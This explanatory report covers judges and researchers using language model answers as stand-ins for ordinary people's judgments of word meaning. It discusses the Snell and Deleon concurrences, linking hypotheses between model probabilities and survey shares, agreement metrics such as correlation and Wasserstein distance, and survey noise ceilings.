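# Using language model answers as stand-ins for human judgment: linking assumptions, correlation with surveys and validation

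## Asking a language model what ordinary people would say

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on very large amounts of human writing, and the models generate text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Some judges, legal scholars, pollsters and behavioural scientists now ask these models questions that would otherwise go to a sample of people, and treat the answers as evidence of what those people would have said.

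A US federal appeals judge asked a language model about the ordinary meaning of a word in the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had sunk a trampoline into a family's back yard, which involved digging a pit, laying drains and building retaining walls with a wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell and, according to her father's lawsuit, struck her face on the wood. Snell asked his insurer to defend him. His policy covered injuries arising from one listed operation, "landscaping", but did not define the word. The insurer refused, and the trial court agreed, holding that landscaping, in common, everyday usage, does not include installing a trampoline.

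Judge Kevin Newsom, one of the three judges on the appeal, spent hours on the word "landscaping". He found no single test in dictionaries. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Photographs of Snell's work did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why. So a clerk asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT's definition included paths, fences and water features as well as plants, for aesthetic or practical purposes. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, was less definite, answering yes under a broad definition and no under one limited to vegetation. Newsom did not record the chatbots' versions or the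 dates of the queries.

The Eleventh Circuit panel decided the case on other grounds. Snell had ticked "No" on his insurance application to a question about whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law makes the application part of the policy, so the panel ruled for the insurer on 28 May 2024 without deciding what "landscaping" means. Newsom joined the ruling and described his experiment in a separate concurrence, which has no binding force. The legal press has since discussed the concurrence. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, in the Colorado Lawyer, calls it provocative.

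Newsom took the answers seriously mainly because of the training data. Judges who look for ordinary meaning want to know "how people talk", and these models train on a large amount of what people write. Newsom cited a figure of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from sources ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. "Landscaping" appears there in trade websites, do-it-yourself guides, news stories and advertisements. In training, a model learns which words tend to precede and follow which, so Newsom inferred that it can give useful statistical predictions of how ordinary people use a word. He also thought that models handle context well (they distinguish the bat in the attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands) and are inexpensive to consult, and he argued that a judge who publishes every query and answer is more open than one who picks among dictionaries.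 His worries included invented facts, speech that never reaches the internet, and lawyers who shop around for a convenient answer. He wanted to use the models only as a source of "additional datapoints" alongside the usual tools.

Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided on 5 September 2024. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken money and stamps, and left within about a minute. As far as the record shows, he touched no one. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase. On 9 August 2024 he asked the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for its ordinary meaning, ten times each, with a new chat each time. The thirty answers varied in length and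 examples, but he found that they shared a core meaning of restraint by tangible force, through bodily contact or some device.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, call questions of this kind "direct queries" and advise judges not to rely on them, in part because very small changes in wording can reverse a chatbot's answer. They would rather judges use a model to test their own reasoning, since it may turn up arguments they have missed. They also expect the practice to spread, and note that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have already used chatbots to interpret law.

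### Why ordinary meaning is partly a question about people

Ordinary meaning is what a text would mean to ordinary speakers of the language, as opposed to lawyers or judges. Courts prefer it partly because it lets citizens know in advance what a law requires and leaves judges less room for private preferences. It matters most for interpretive questions, such as the one about the trampoline, where competent speakers may disagree about whether a text or concept applies to described facts.

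*Facebook v. Duguid* turned on what counts as an "automatic telephone dialing system" under the federal robocall law, SCOTUSblog reported. At oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle such questions would probably be to poll 100 "ordinary speakers of English and ask them what it means". *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) observes that jurists often treat the search for ordinary meaning as an attempt to discover a fact about how people understand language. In *Deleon*, Newsom wrote that the ideal gauge would be a survey of every living speaker of American English, but he conceded that nobody could carry one out.

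Before asking what ordinary people would say, somebody has to decide which people to ask, what they should read, which period's usage counts, and how large a majority makes a meaning ordinary. A poll can't settle these choices. Mouritsen notes in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* that US courts have no agreed definition of ordinary meaning, and that judges who invoke it usually don't state their assumptions about context, period and speech community. Justice Antonin Scalia at different times described ordinary meaning as what an ordinary speaker would think, how an ordinary member of Congress would read the text, and what a reasonable person would gather from the text alongside the rest of the law. These definitions could give different answers, as could different periods and regions. The oldest sense of "car" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is a wheeled vehicle, usually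 horse-drawn. In *Snell*, Newsom reported asking ChatGPT about "toboggan" and getting only the sled, although in the American South and Midland the word can also mean a stocking cap.

Before chatbots, judges had four main tools for working out a word's ordinary meaning. They consulted their own intuition, often with the help of hypothetical cases, and they consulted dictionaries. More recently, some have searched corpora, which are large collections of real text, to count how writers use a word, and some have looked at surveys. Only surveys collect answers directly from the people concerned. Tobia ran experiments to test whether dictionaries and corpora reliably reflect what people understand. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes how other scholars put the questions from decided cases to ordinary people and check whether the judges' readings match their answers. Newsom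 found surveys interesting but "wildly impractical", since judges and lawyers have neither the time nor the money to run them, and he hoped a chatbot could be a practical alternative.

### The proxy claim

Both concurrences rely on an inference that this literature has to test, which this report calls the proxy claim. The claim is that one can read a model's answer as evidence of how a stated group of people would answer. The group has to be stated because a model could be a fair guide to the views of American homeowners and a poor one to those of Alabama landscapers. Evidence is a weaker standard than equivalence, so a model can be wrong fairly often and still be worth consulting, provided that its answers tend to differ when people's answers differ.

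The claim that a model's answers match what ordinary people would say is easy to confuse with the claim that those answers are legally correct. In *Snell*, Snell would have lost even if every English speaker had said the trampoline was landscaping, because of the box he ticked on his application.

A model may also predict what a court will do instead of reporting what ordinary people would say. In *Deleon*, all three judges thought that the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" does not cover a robber who merely points a gun, but they all voted to uphold the longer sentence because their court's earlier decisions bound them. A correct prediction of the ruling would have been a bad report of ordinary usage as those judges saw it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ask models about insurance disputes, and they too distinguish how ordinary speakers would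 understand a clause from the "correct" reading and from the way a judge would resolve the dispute. They therefore doubt that a model specialised in law, or a test against legal experts, would be suitable for finding out how ordinary speakers understand a clause.

### What a model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. The token probability of "yes" is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next output. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the usual conversion is

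$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting chosen by the user or the provider. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1, and everything else scores so low that it can be ignored. At a temperature of 1 the model will output "yes" about 73 times in 100. At 0.5 it will do so about 88 times in 100, and as the temperature approaches zero, practically always. The scores are the same throughout. A user who sees ten identical answers therefore cannot tell whether "no" was a close second unless the temperature is known, and Newsom could neither see nor adjust it in the free chatbots he used. Researchers with access to the probabilities can read them directly. Purushothama and colleagues do this with the first token of the answer.

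What the probabilities mean depends on how the developer trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its probabilities roughly reflect what tends to follow in documents like those it trained on. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on sample answers, and usually on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds helpfully to requests. This shifts its probabilities towards the kind of answer the trainers rewarded. Chatbots are products built on such models, often with hidden instructions from the provider. A reasoning model has had still more training and writes a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. That text often determines the answer, so the token probability of "yes" or "no" at that point may be close to 0 or 1 even if a second run would give the opposite answer. Estimating how often such a model gives each answer therefore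 requires running it many times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models Newsom used in August 2024, were instruction-tuned models without this reasoning stage, which the leading models of late 2026 have.

These differences weaken Newsom's argument from training data. It fits a base model best, but he queried chatbots, whose later training aims at something other than reproducing common usage. Even for a base model, predicting the next word in documents is a different task from predicting how a sampled person would answer a question about a trampoline, which hardly anyone has written about. Purushothama and colleagues suggest that a chatbot asked about meaning probably imitates what people say about language in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, much more than how they use it. If so, ChatGPT's definition of landscaping was partly a blend of the dictionaries Newsom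 had already found inadequate, and its agreement with them is weak evidence. They allow, though, that a model that accurately summarized ordinary people's opinions about meaning could be a reliable and cheap tool, however it learned them. Whether any model does so has to be tested by comparing its answers with people's, since the size of its training set cannot show this.

### Survey shares, stability and validity

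The human side of that comparison is a survey distribution, which is the proportion of respondents who chose each answer. If 100 people say whether the trampoline is landscaping, and 55 say yes, 35 say no and 10 cannot decide, the distribution is 55, 35 and 10 per cent, and the human share for "yes" is 0.55. If a chatbot answers only "yes", it matches the most common answer, but it would match equally well if 95 people had said yes, and a court might treat those two situations very differently.

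A survey share is an estimate. For a random sample of $n$ people and a share $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 55 in 100 is about 0.05. The usual 95 per cent interval is then about 45 to 65 per cent, so Roberts's poll of 100 speakers would not show whether most people say yes. With 1,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to about 3 points either way. This margin covers only random sampling error, not errors from sampling the wrong group or wording the question badly. Repeating a question to a chatbot is no substitute for adding respondents. Thirty answers from three models give a judge more information about those models, but they are not equivalent to answers from thirty speakers.

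When a model's answers cluster, that shows the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives much the same result when repeated, but not that it is valid, meaning that it tracks what it is supposed to measure. Newsom's reading of his *Deleon* results runs into this difficulty, because he reasoned that answers clustering around a common core should make one more confident that the model was getting at the "correct" response. A program that answers "yes, covered" to every insurance question is perfectly reliable but gives no information about what people think. Suppose, less extremely, that a model says yes on 90 per cent of the items where most people say yes, and also on 80 per cent of the items where most people say no. Someone who began with even odds that most people would say yes, and then heard the model say yes, should raise that probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.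 Asking the model again would add almost nothing if it always repeats itself. Agreement among several chatbots is somewhat better evidence, but their developers train them on overlapping text and by similar methods, so they may well share their mistakes.

Reliability still matters, because an answer that changes with a trivial rewording is a poor guide to anything. Purushothama and colleagues treat two conditions as necessary. A model's judgments should hold steady across question variants, which are rewordings meant to leave the content unchanged, and they should approximate the judgments of lay readers. Newsom's thirty queries test neither condition, since he never varied the wording and had no survey to compare with the answers.

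Testing the second condition requires another explicit assumption, called a linking hypothesis, because a token probability and a percentage of people are different kinds of quantity. A linking hypothesis connects a measurable model output to the human quantity a researcher takes it to represent. For example, a researcher might assume that the more probability a model gives to "yes" on an item, the larger the share of surveyed people who will answer yes.

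## Linking a model's output to survey answers and computing the agreement

Inferring what people think from a model's output requires three assumptions. The first is that the chosen output is a suitable one to measure. The second is that this measure tracks the share of people who give a particular answer. The third is that whatever holds for the people and items in the survey also holds for the population and question at issue, such as Alabama homeowners and a question about one trampoline. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold, so it helps to state and test them separately.

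### From the model to a measure

The most direct measure is the token probability. A researcher asks the question, ends the prompt with a cue such as "Final answer is:", and records the probability that the next token is "yes". Purushothama and colleagues add up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", which are separate tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also describes restricting the model's vocabulary to the permitted answers, and reading the probabilities only after a fixed opening phrase. The choice of method affects the result when a model often begins with something other than an answer. Suppose "yes" gets 0.30, "no" gets 0.20, and openings such as "It depends" get the remaining 0.50. The measure is 0.30 if the researcher uses the raw probability, and 0.60 if the researcher divides it by the total for "yes" and "no".

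Many providers of closed models reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. Researchers therefore usually run the same question many times and compute the share of "yes" answers, which is also the natural measure for a reasoning model. With ten runs per chatbot, the number Newsom used in *Deleon*, the standard error can be as large as 0.16, by the same formula as for a survey share. The share also depends on the temperature, and there is no reason to treat the share at any one setting as the model's real share.

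Repeated runs can also produce only a few different answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B named only two different destinations across 300 separate requests that each asked for one destination from Indianapolis airport. It named 35 in response to a single request for a whole distribution of destinations.

A researcher can also ask the model to estimate how people would answer, for instance what percentage of ordinary English speakers would say yes. The figures it writes are often called a verbalized distribution. This method needs only one call and works with any chatbot, but the model is now forecasting a survey instead of answering it. If the survey is public, the model may have been trained on the results.

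Researchers can also prompt the model to answer as a persona, such as a 60-year-old Republican woman in Ohio. They repeat this for a few hundred profiles and count the answers as though the profiles were respondents, which produces a "silicon sample". The share of yes answers in the sample depends on both the model and the mix of profiles the researchers chose.

### Stated judgments and probabilities

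These measures can disagree, even for one model and one question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model has learned about English. For grammatical agreement, the first is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The second is to quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

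Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions, using four tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to judging which of two sentences was better English. The six models, none newer than 2022, were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave more accurate results than asking. The further a question moved from plain word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the direct measure. Hu and Levy argue that a wrong answer to a question about language is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because answering also requires it to report what it has learned. They don't conclude that researchers should stop asking questions.

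Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made a similar comparison with 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One experiment used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. The models' stated preferences and their probabilities both usually favored the right sentence, but the two agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the harder pairs, the correlation between the strength of a model's stated preference and the strength of its probability preference never exceeded 0.25.

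Song and colleagues also tested whether models have special access to their own predictions. If they do, a model's stated answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage. For models with 70 billion parameters or more, asking the model directly gave more accurate results than reading its probabilities, which reverses the pattern in the smaller models and in Hu and Levy's older ones.

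These results further weaken Newsom's argument from training data, since they give no support for reading a chatbot's statement about "landscaping" as a report of the model's own word statistics. They aren't conclusive, because they concern grammar and word prediction and included no reasoning models. They are less of a problem for the proxy claim, which requires only that some measure tracks people's answers. Survey respondents also give stated judgments about language, so a model's stated judgments might predict theirs better than its probabilities do, even if those judgments describe the probabilities badly.

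In opinion surveys, the measured agreement can depend on how the answer is taken from the model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, values and books. They scored each attempt by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average, and its raw token probabilities by 0.550. Dividing the answers evenly among the options would have scored 0.363, which is better than the raw probabilities.

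Part of the problem was that GPT-4's probabilities were too extreme. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities with one constant, cut its average distance to 0.273. So the probabilities did carry information about people's answers, but they needed rescaling. The same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance went from 0.495 to 0.469. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, but the results were much closer when they asked for percentages or a string of 30 flips.

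*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, also found that stated distributions beat token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model it tested. But in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), calibrated token probabilities from smaller Llama models came closest to the human answers in 10 of 24 settings. Opinions about politics or books also differ from judgments about what an insurance clause means, so a researcher who studies clauses would have to test which measure works best for those judgments.

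### From the measure to the human share

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use linking hypotheses for much the same purpose. Surprisal theory holds that the less expected a word is in its context, the more effort it takes to process. A word's surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is its probability given the words before it, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The theory is about mental effort, but the experiments measure reading times in milliseconds, so testing it requires a linking hypothesis that relates the two, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains.

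Surprisal theory predicts only that effort rises with surprisal. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) separately tests the additional hypothesis that reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal. Regressions that allowed only a straight line predicted reading times as well as more flexible ones, although other studies have disagreed about the shape of the relationship.

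Researchers who compare models with surveys face a similar choice. With a linear link, they assume that each extra point of model probability adds the same amount to the predicted human share. Purushothama and colleagues use a linear link for insurance disputes. With a monotonic link, researchers assume only that items with a higher model measure have a higher human share, and the size of the increase can vary. With a majority link, they assume only that most people say yes whenever the model's measure passes some threshold.

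The conclusions a judge could draw depend on which of these links holds. If the link is monotonic, a judge could learn that people are readier to call a retaining wall landscaping than a trampoline, but not what percentage would say so of either. A majority link gives a yes or no for each item but doesn't distinguish 55 per cent agreement from 95. A linear link gives the percentage but is less robust. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.88 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so a link that was linear at the first temperature is no longer linear at the second. The change preserves the order of the items and the side of 0.5 on which each one falls, as long as "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers.

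Human answers also need a linking assumption. Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, studied how often people take "or" to exclude "both". They showed online participants a card with a cat and a dog, along with the guess "There is a cat or a dog on the card". Among participants who could answer "wrong", "neither" or "right", 23 per cent chose "wrong" and 11 per cent chose "neither". The rate of exclusive readings is therefore 23 per cent if only "wrong" counts, and 34 per cent if "neither" counts too. A group that could answer only "wrong" or "right" answered "wrong" 38 per cent of the time.

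A "can't decide" option in an insurance survey raises the same problem. In the imagined trampoline poll, 10 of the 100 people were undecided, and excluding them raises the human share for "yes" from 0.55 to 0.61.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another. They treat agreement as a property of the model and the link together, and advise researchers to try several links. They also note that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better. That is a reason not to assume that the much stronger models of late 2026 are better guides to people's answers, although reading times and survey answers are different things.

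A flexible linking function can also hide a model's poor predictions. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) used a linking function with two adjustable parameters to turn a language model's scores into choice proportions. Averaged over the items in each experimental condition, these proportions matched the human ones. The model's predictions for individual items, which are the kind a court needs, were clearly incompatible with the human data.

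### From the survey to the question at issue

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how behavioural scientists justify using model answers in place of human ones. Often, researchers collect some human answers, show that a model's answers agree with them, and then rely on the model for questions that nobody has put to people. Some extend the result only to close variants of the tested experiment, such as the same game with a different number of rounds. Others claim that their model can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Hullman and colleagues note that this approach gives no statistical guarantee that agreement on the tested questions carries over to new ones.

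Surveys of ordinary meaning can differ from court cases in two ways. The survey panel may read a clause differently from the people whose understanding counts in the case. The test items may also differ, because researchers tend to include clear cases as well as doubtful ones, while lawsuits over meaning are mostly about doubtful ones. If a model's agreement with the survey comes mainly from separating clear inclusions from clear exclusions, that agreement will overstate how useful the model is to a court.

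### Computing agreement on five items

Suppose researchers have surveyed people on five yes-or-no items and recorded the probability a model gives the token "yes" on each, with the rest going to "no".

| Item | Human share for "yes" | Model probability of "yes" | Model minus human | Most people answer | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.49 | −0.41 | yes | no |
| B | 0.7 | 0.47 | −0.23 | yes | no |
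| C | 0.6 | 0.46 | −0.14 | yes | no |
| D | 0.3 | 0.43 | +0.13 | no | no |
| E | 0.1 | 0.41 | +0.31 | no | no |

Write $h_i$ for the human share on item $i$, $m_i$ for the model measure, $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for their averages, and $N$ for the number of items. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The averages here are 0.52 for people and 0.452 for the model. On every item, the model's distance from its average is exactly a tenth of the human figure's distance from the human average, so $r$ is 1. Adding a constant to all the model's figures, or multiplying them by any positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged.

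Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's $r$ computed on the ranks of the items instead of their values. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

It is also 1 here, and it suits a link that is assumed only to be monotonic. It ignores the size of the gaps between items, so it would still be 1 if the model's probabilities were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. It can also be lower because the model swaps two items whose human shares differ only by sampling error.

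The slope $b$ and intercept $a$ describe the straight line that best predicts the human share from the model measure:

$$\hat h_i = a + b\,m_i, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}, \qquad a = \bar h - b\,\bar m$$

If the model's probabilities matched the human shares, the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0. Here they are 10 and −4. All five points lie on this line, but predictions from it would be unreliable. A rewording that moved the model's probability by 0.02 would move the predicted human share saying yes by 0.2, and a model probability of 0.51 would give a predicted share of 110 per cent. The slope and intercept also don't show how widely the points scatter around the line.

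$R^2$ measures that scatter, as the proportion of the variation in human shares that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\hat h_i)^2}{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}$$

If the predictions come from the fitted line, $R^2$ equals $r^2$, which is 1 here. It then does not show the slope, or even the direction of the relationship, since correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 both give 0.25. If the researcher instead uses the model's probabilities directly as the predictions, $R^2$ is $1 - 0.3536/0.408$, or about 0.13, and it can be negative with other data. Papers use the same symbol for both versions, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

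Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

In the example, the mean absolute error is 1.22/5, or 0.244. Guessing 0.5 for every item would give 0.26, so the model's probabilities, read as percentages of people, are barely better than that constant guess. Mean absolute error also doesn't measure whether the model distinguishes between items. If all the human shares lay between 0.55 and 0.65, a constant guess of 0.6 would never be off by more than 0.05, even though it carries no information about any particular item.

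Majority agreement is the proportion of items on which the model's answer matches the answer most people gave. The model's probability of "yes" is below 0.5 on all five items, so its answer is always "no" and matches on two. A program that always answered "yes" would match on three. Majority agreement ignores the size of the majority, so a 60 per cent majority counts as much as a 90 per cent one. It also depends on the threshold for counting a probability as "yes"; with a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the model would have matched on all five. But that threshold was chosen using the human answers, so the researcher would have to test it on new items before trusting it.

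On the same ten numbers, the model correlates perfectly with the survey, has an error barely smaller than that of blind guessing, and predicts the majority answer less often than a program that always says "yes". A researcher who has human answers to fit the line could make good use of this model, but a judge who asked it the five questions in a chat window would most likely get "no" each time and learn nothing from it.

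Error and correlation can also rank models differently when their answers are compared with real surveys. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest mean absolute error, 0.68, but also the lowest average correlation across societies, 0.23. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.33, with an error of 0.85. All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, which a correlation would not show.

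### Comparing whole distributions

When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers often compare the two distributions directly. Let $P_k$ be the human share and $Q_k$ the model's share for answer $k$, and let $M_k$ be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For item A, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.49 and 0.51, it is about 0.39. As *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) notes, many papers instead report its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For item A that would be 0.15, which looks like much closer agreement.

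The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other. With $K$ equally spaced answers, and $F_P(k)$ and $F_Q(k)$ for the proportion of answers at or below step $k$, the version scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

For a yes-or-no item, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute difference between the two shares, which is 0.41 for item A. On longer scales, it also accounts for how far apart the answers are, which the Jensen-Shannon distance does not. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. A model that always answers "agree" and a model that always answers "strongly disagree" both have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1, because neither model ever gives the respondents' answer. Their Wasserstein distances are 0.25 and 1, respectively.

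The Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't measure how near a wrong answer is to the right one. The Wasserstein distance does, but only if the answers have an order and the researcher can defend the spacing between them. For example, it isn't obvious that "can't decide" lies halfway between "covered" and "not covered". For unordered answers, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends total variation, the measure Meister and colleagues use.

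Neither distance shows whether the model leaned too far towards "yes" or "no", and an average over items may not reveal that a model gives every item the same distribution. In the five-item example, a model that put the chance of "yes" at 0.52 for every item would have an average Wasserstein distance of 0.256, almost the same as the 0.244 of a model that ranks the items perfectly. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that the choice among such metrics can be arbitrary, and that nobody can call a value large or small without a baseline.

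One natural baseline is the distance between two human populations. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to test four small open models: LLaMA 3 8B, EuroLLM 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. He measured the average squared difference between mean answers after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. The United States and the United Kingdom differed by 0.009, and Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the countries he compared, differed by 0.069. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering and he sampled its answers repeatedly, it differed from the American public by 0.022. When he used the same prompt but always took the most probable next token, it differed by 0.188.

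Libovický also computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an asymmetric relative of the Jensen-Shannon measure. Its correlation with the squared difference was only 0.47 across his set-ups and 0.28 for LLaMA 3, so a set-up that looked good on one measure could look poor on the other. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, found a similar conflict among 252 silicon samples of the same 85 people, made with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. His criteria included how well the samples ranked individuals and how their answers to different scales correlated, which matter more for polls than for a single clause. Because researchers can choose from so many set-ups and measures, a good result is weak evidence unless they chose the combination in advance or confirmed it on new items.

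### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would have an $R^2$ below 1, because the human shares contain sampling error. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in brain imaging and defines the noise ceiling as the performance expected from the true model when the test data are noisy.

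For survey shares the ceiling follows from a short calculation. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of the whole population that would say yes to item $i$. A survey of $n$ people per item observes $h_i = \pi_i + e_i$, where the sampling error $e_i$ has variance $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)/n$. Suppose that across items the true shares have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The average of $\pi_i^2$ is then $\mu^2+\tau^2$, so the average sampling variance is

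$$\bar v = \frac{\mu - (\mu^2+\tau^2)}{n} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{n}$$

The observed shares vary by $\tau^2+\bar v$ in total. A perfect model predicts $\pi_i$ exactly and leaves only $\bar v$ unexplained, so the highest $R^2$ one can expect is

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\bar v}$$

With 30 answers per item, a mean share of 0.6 and a true variance of 0.09, the average sampling variance is $(0.24-0.09)/30 = 0.005$, and the ceiling is $0.09/0.095$, or about 0.95. The ceiling on $r$ is its square root, about 0.97. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the same relationship for ratings averaged over several people. The insurance survey that Purushothama and colleagues use has about 30 answers per item. If its items vary about this much, sampling error can explain only a small part of any poor fit.

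Researchers can't observe the true variance, but they can estimate it by averaging $h_i(1-h_i)/(n-1)$ over the items and subtracting the result from the variance of the observed shares. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also describe a method that needs no variance formula. The researcher randomly splits the answers to each item into two halves, correlates the two sets of shares across items, and converts that correlation $c$ to $2c/(1+c)$ to correct for each half having only half the answers. In the example, two halves of 15 answers would correlate at about 0.90, which the conversion again raises to 0.95.

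The ceiling depends heavily on how much the items differ. If the true variance were 0.01 instead of 0.09, as it might be in a survey of only close cases, the same 30 answers per item would give a ceiling of only 0.57. Raising it back to 0.93 would take about 300 answers per item. A low $R^2$ on close cases may therefore be partly due to sampling noise in the survey.

Majority agreement has a ceiling as well. If 60 per cent of the population would say "yes" to an item, a sample of 30 will show a majority for "no" about one time in ten, and a model that correctly answered "yes" would then be marked wrong. Scores can also land above the ceiling by luck, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out, because a finite set of items is itself a sample. Like a survey's margin of error, the ceiling reflects only random error, so a badly designed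 survey can still have a ceiling of 0.99.

### Uncertainty when the items are the units

An agreement score averages over items, so its precision depends mainly on the number of items. Suppose 1,300 people judge 20 insurance scenarios and the model's measure correlates with the human shares at 0.7. The sample size for this correlation is 20, and by the standard approximation its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87. With 138 scenarios, the number in the insurance survey, it would run from 0.60 to 0.78. More respondents per scenario would raise the noise ceiling but do little to narrow the interval. Majority agreement is no more precise, since 16 matches out of 20 are compatible with a long-run rate between about 58 and 92 per cent.

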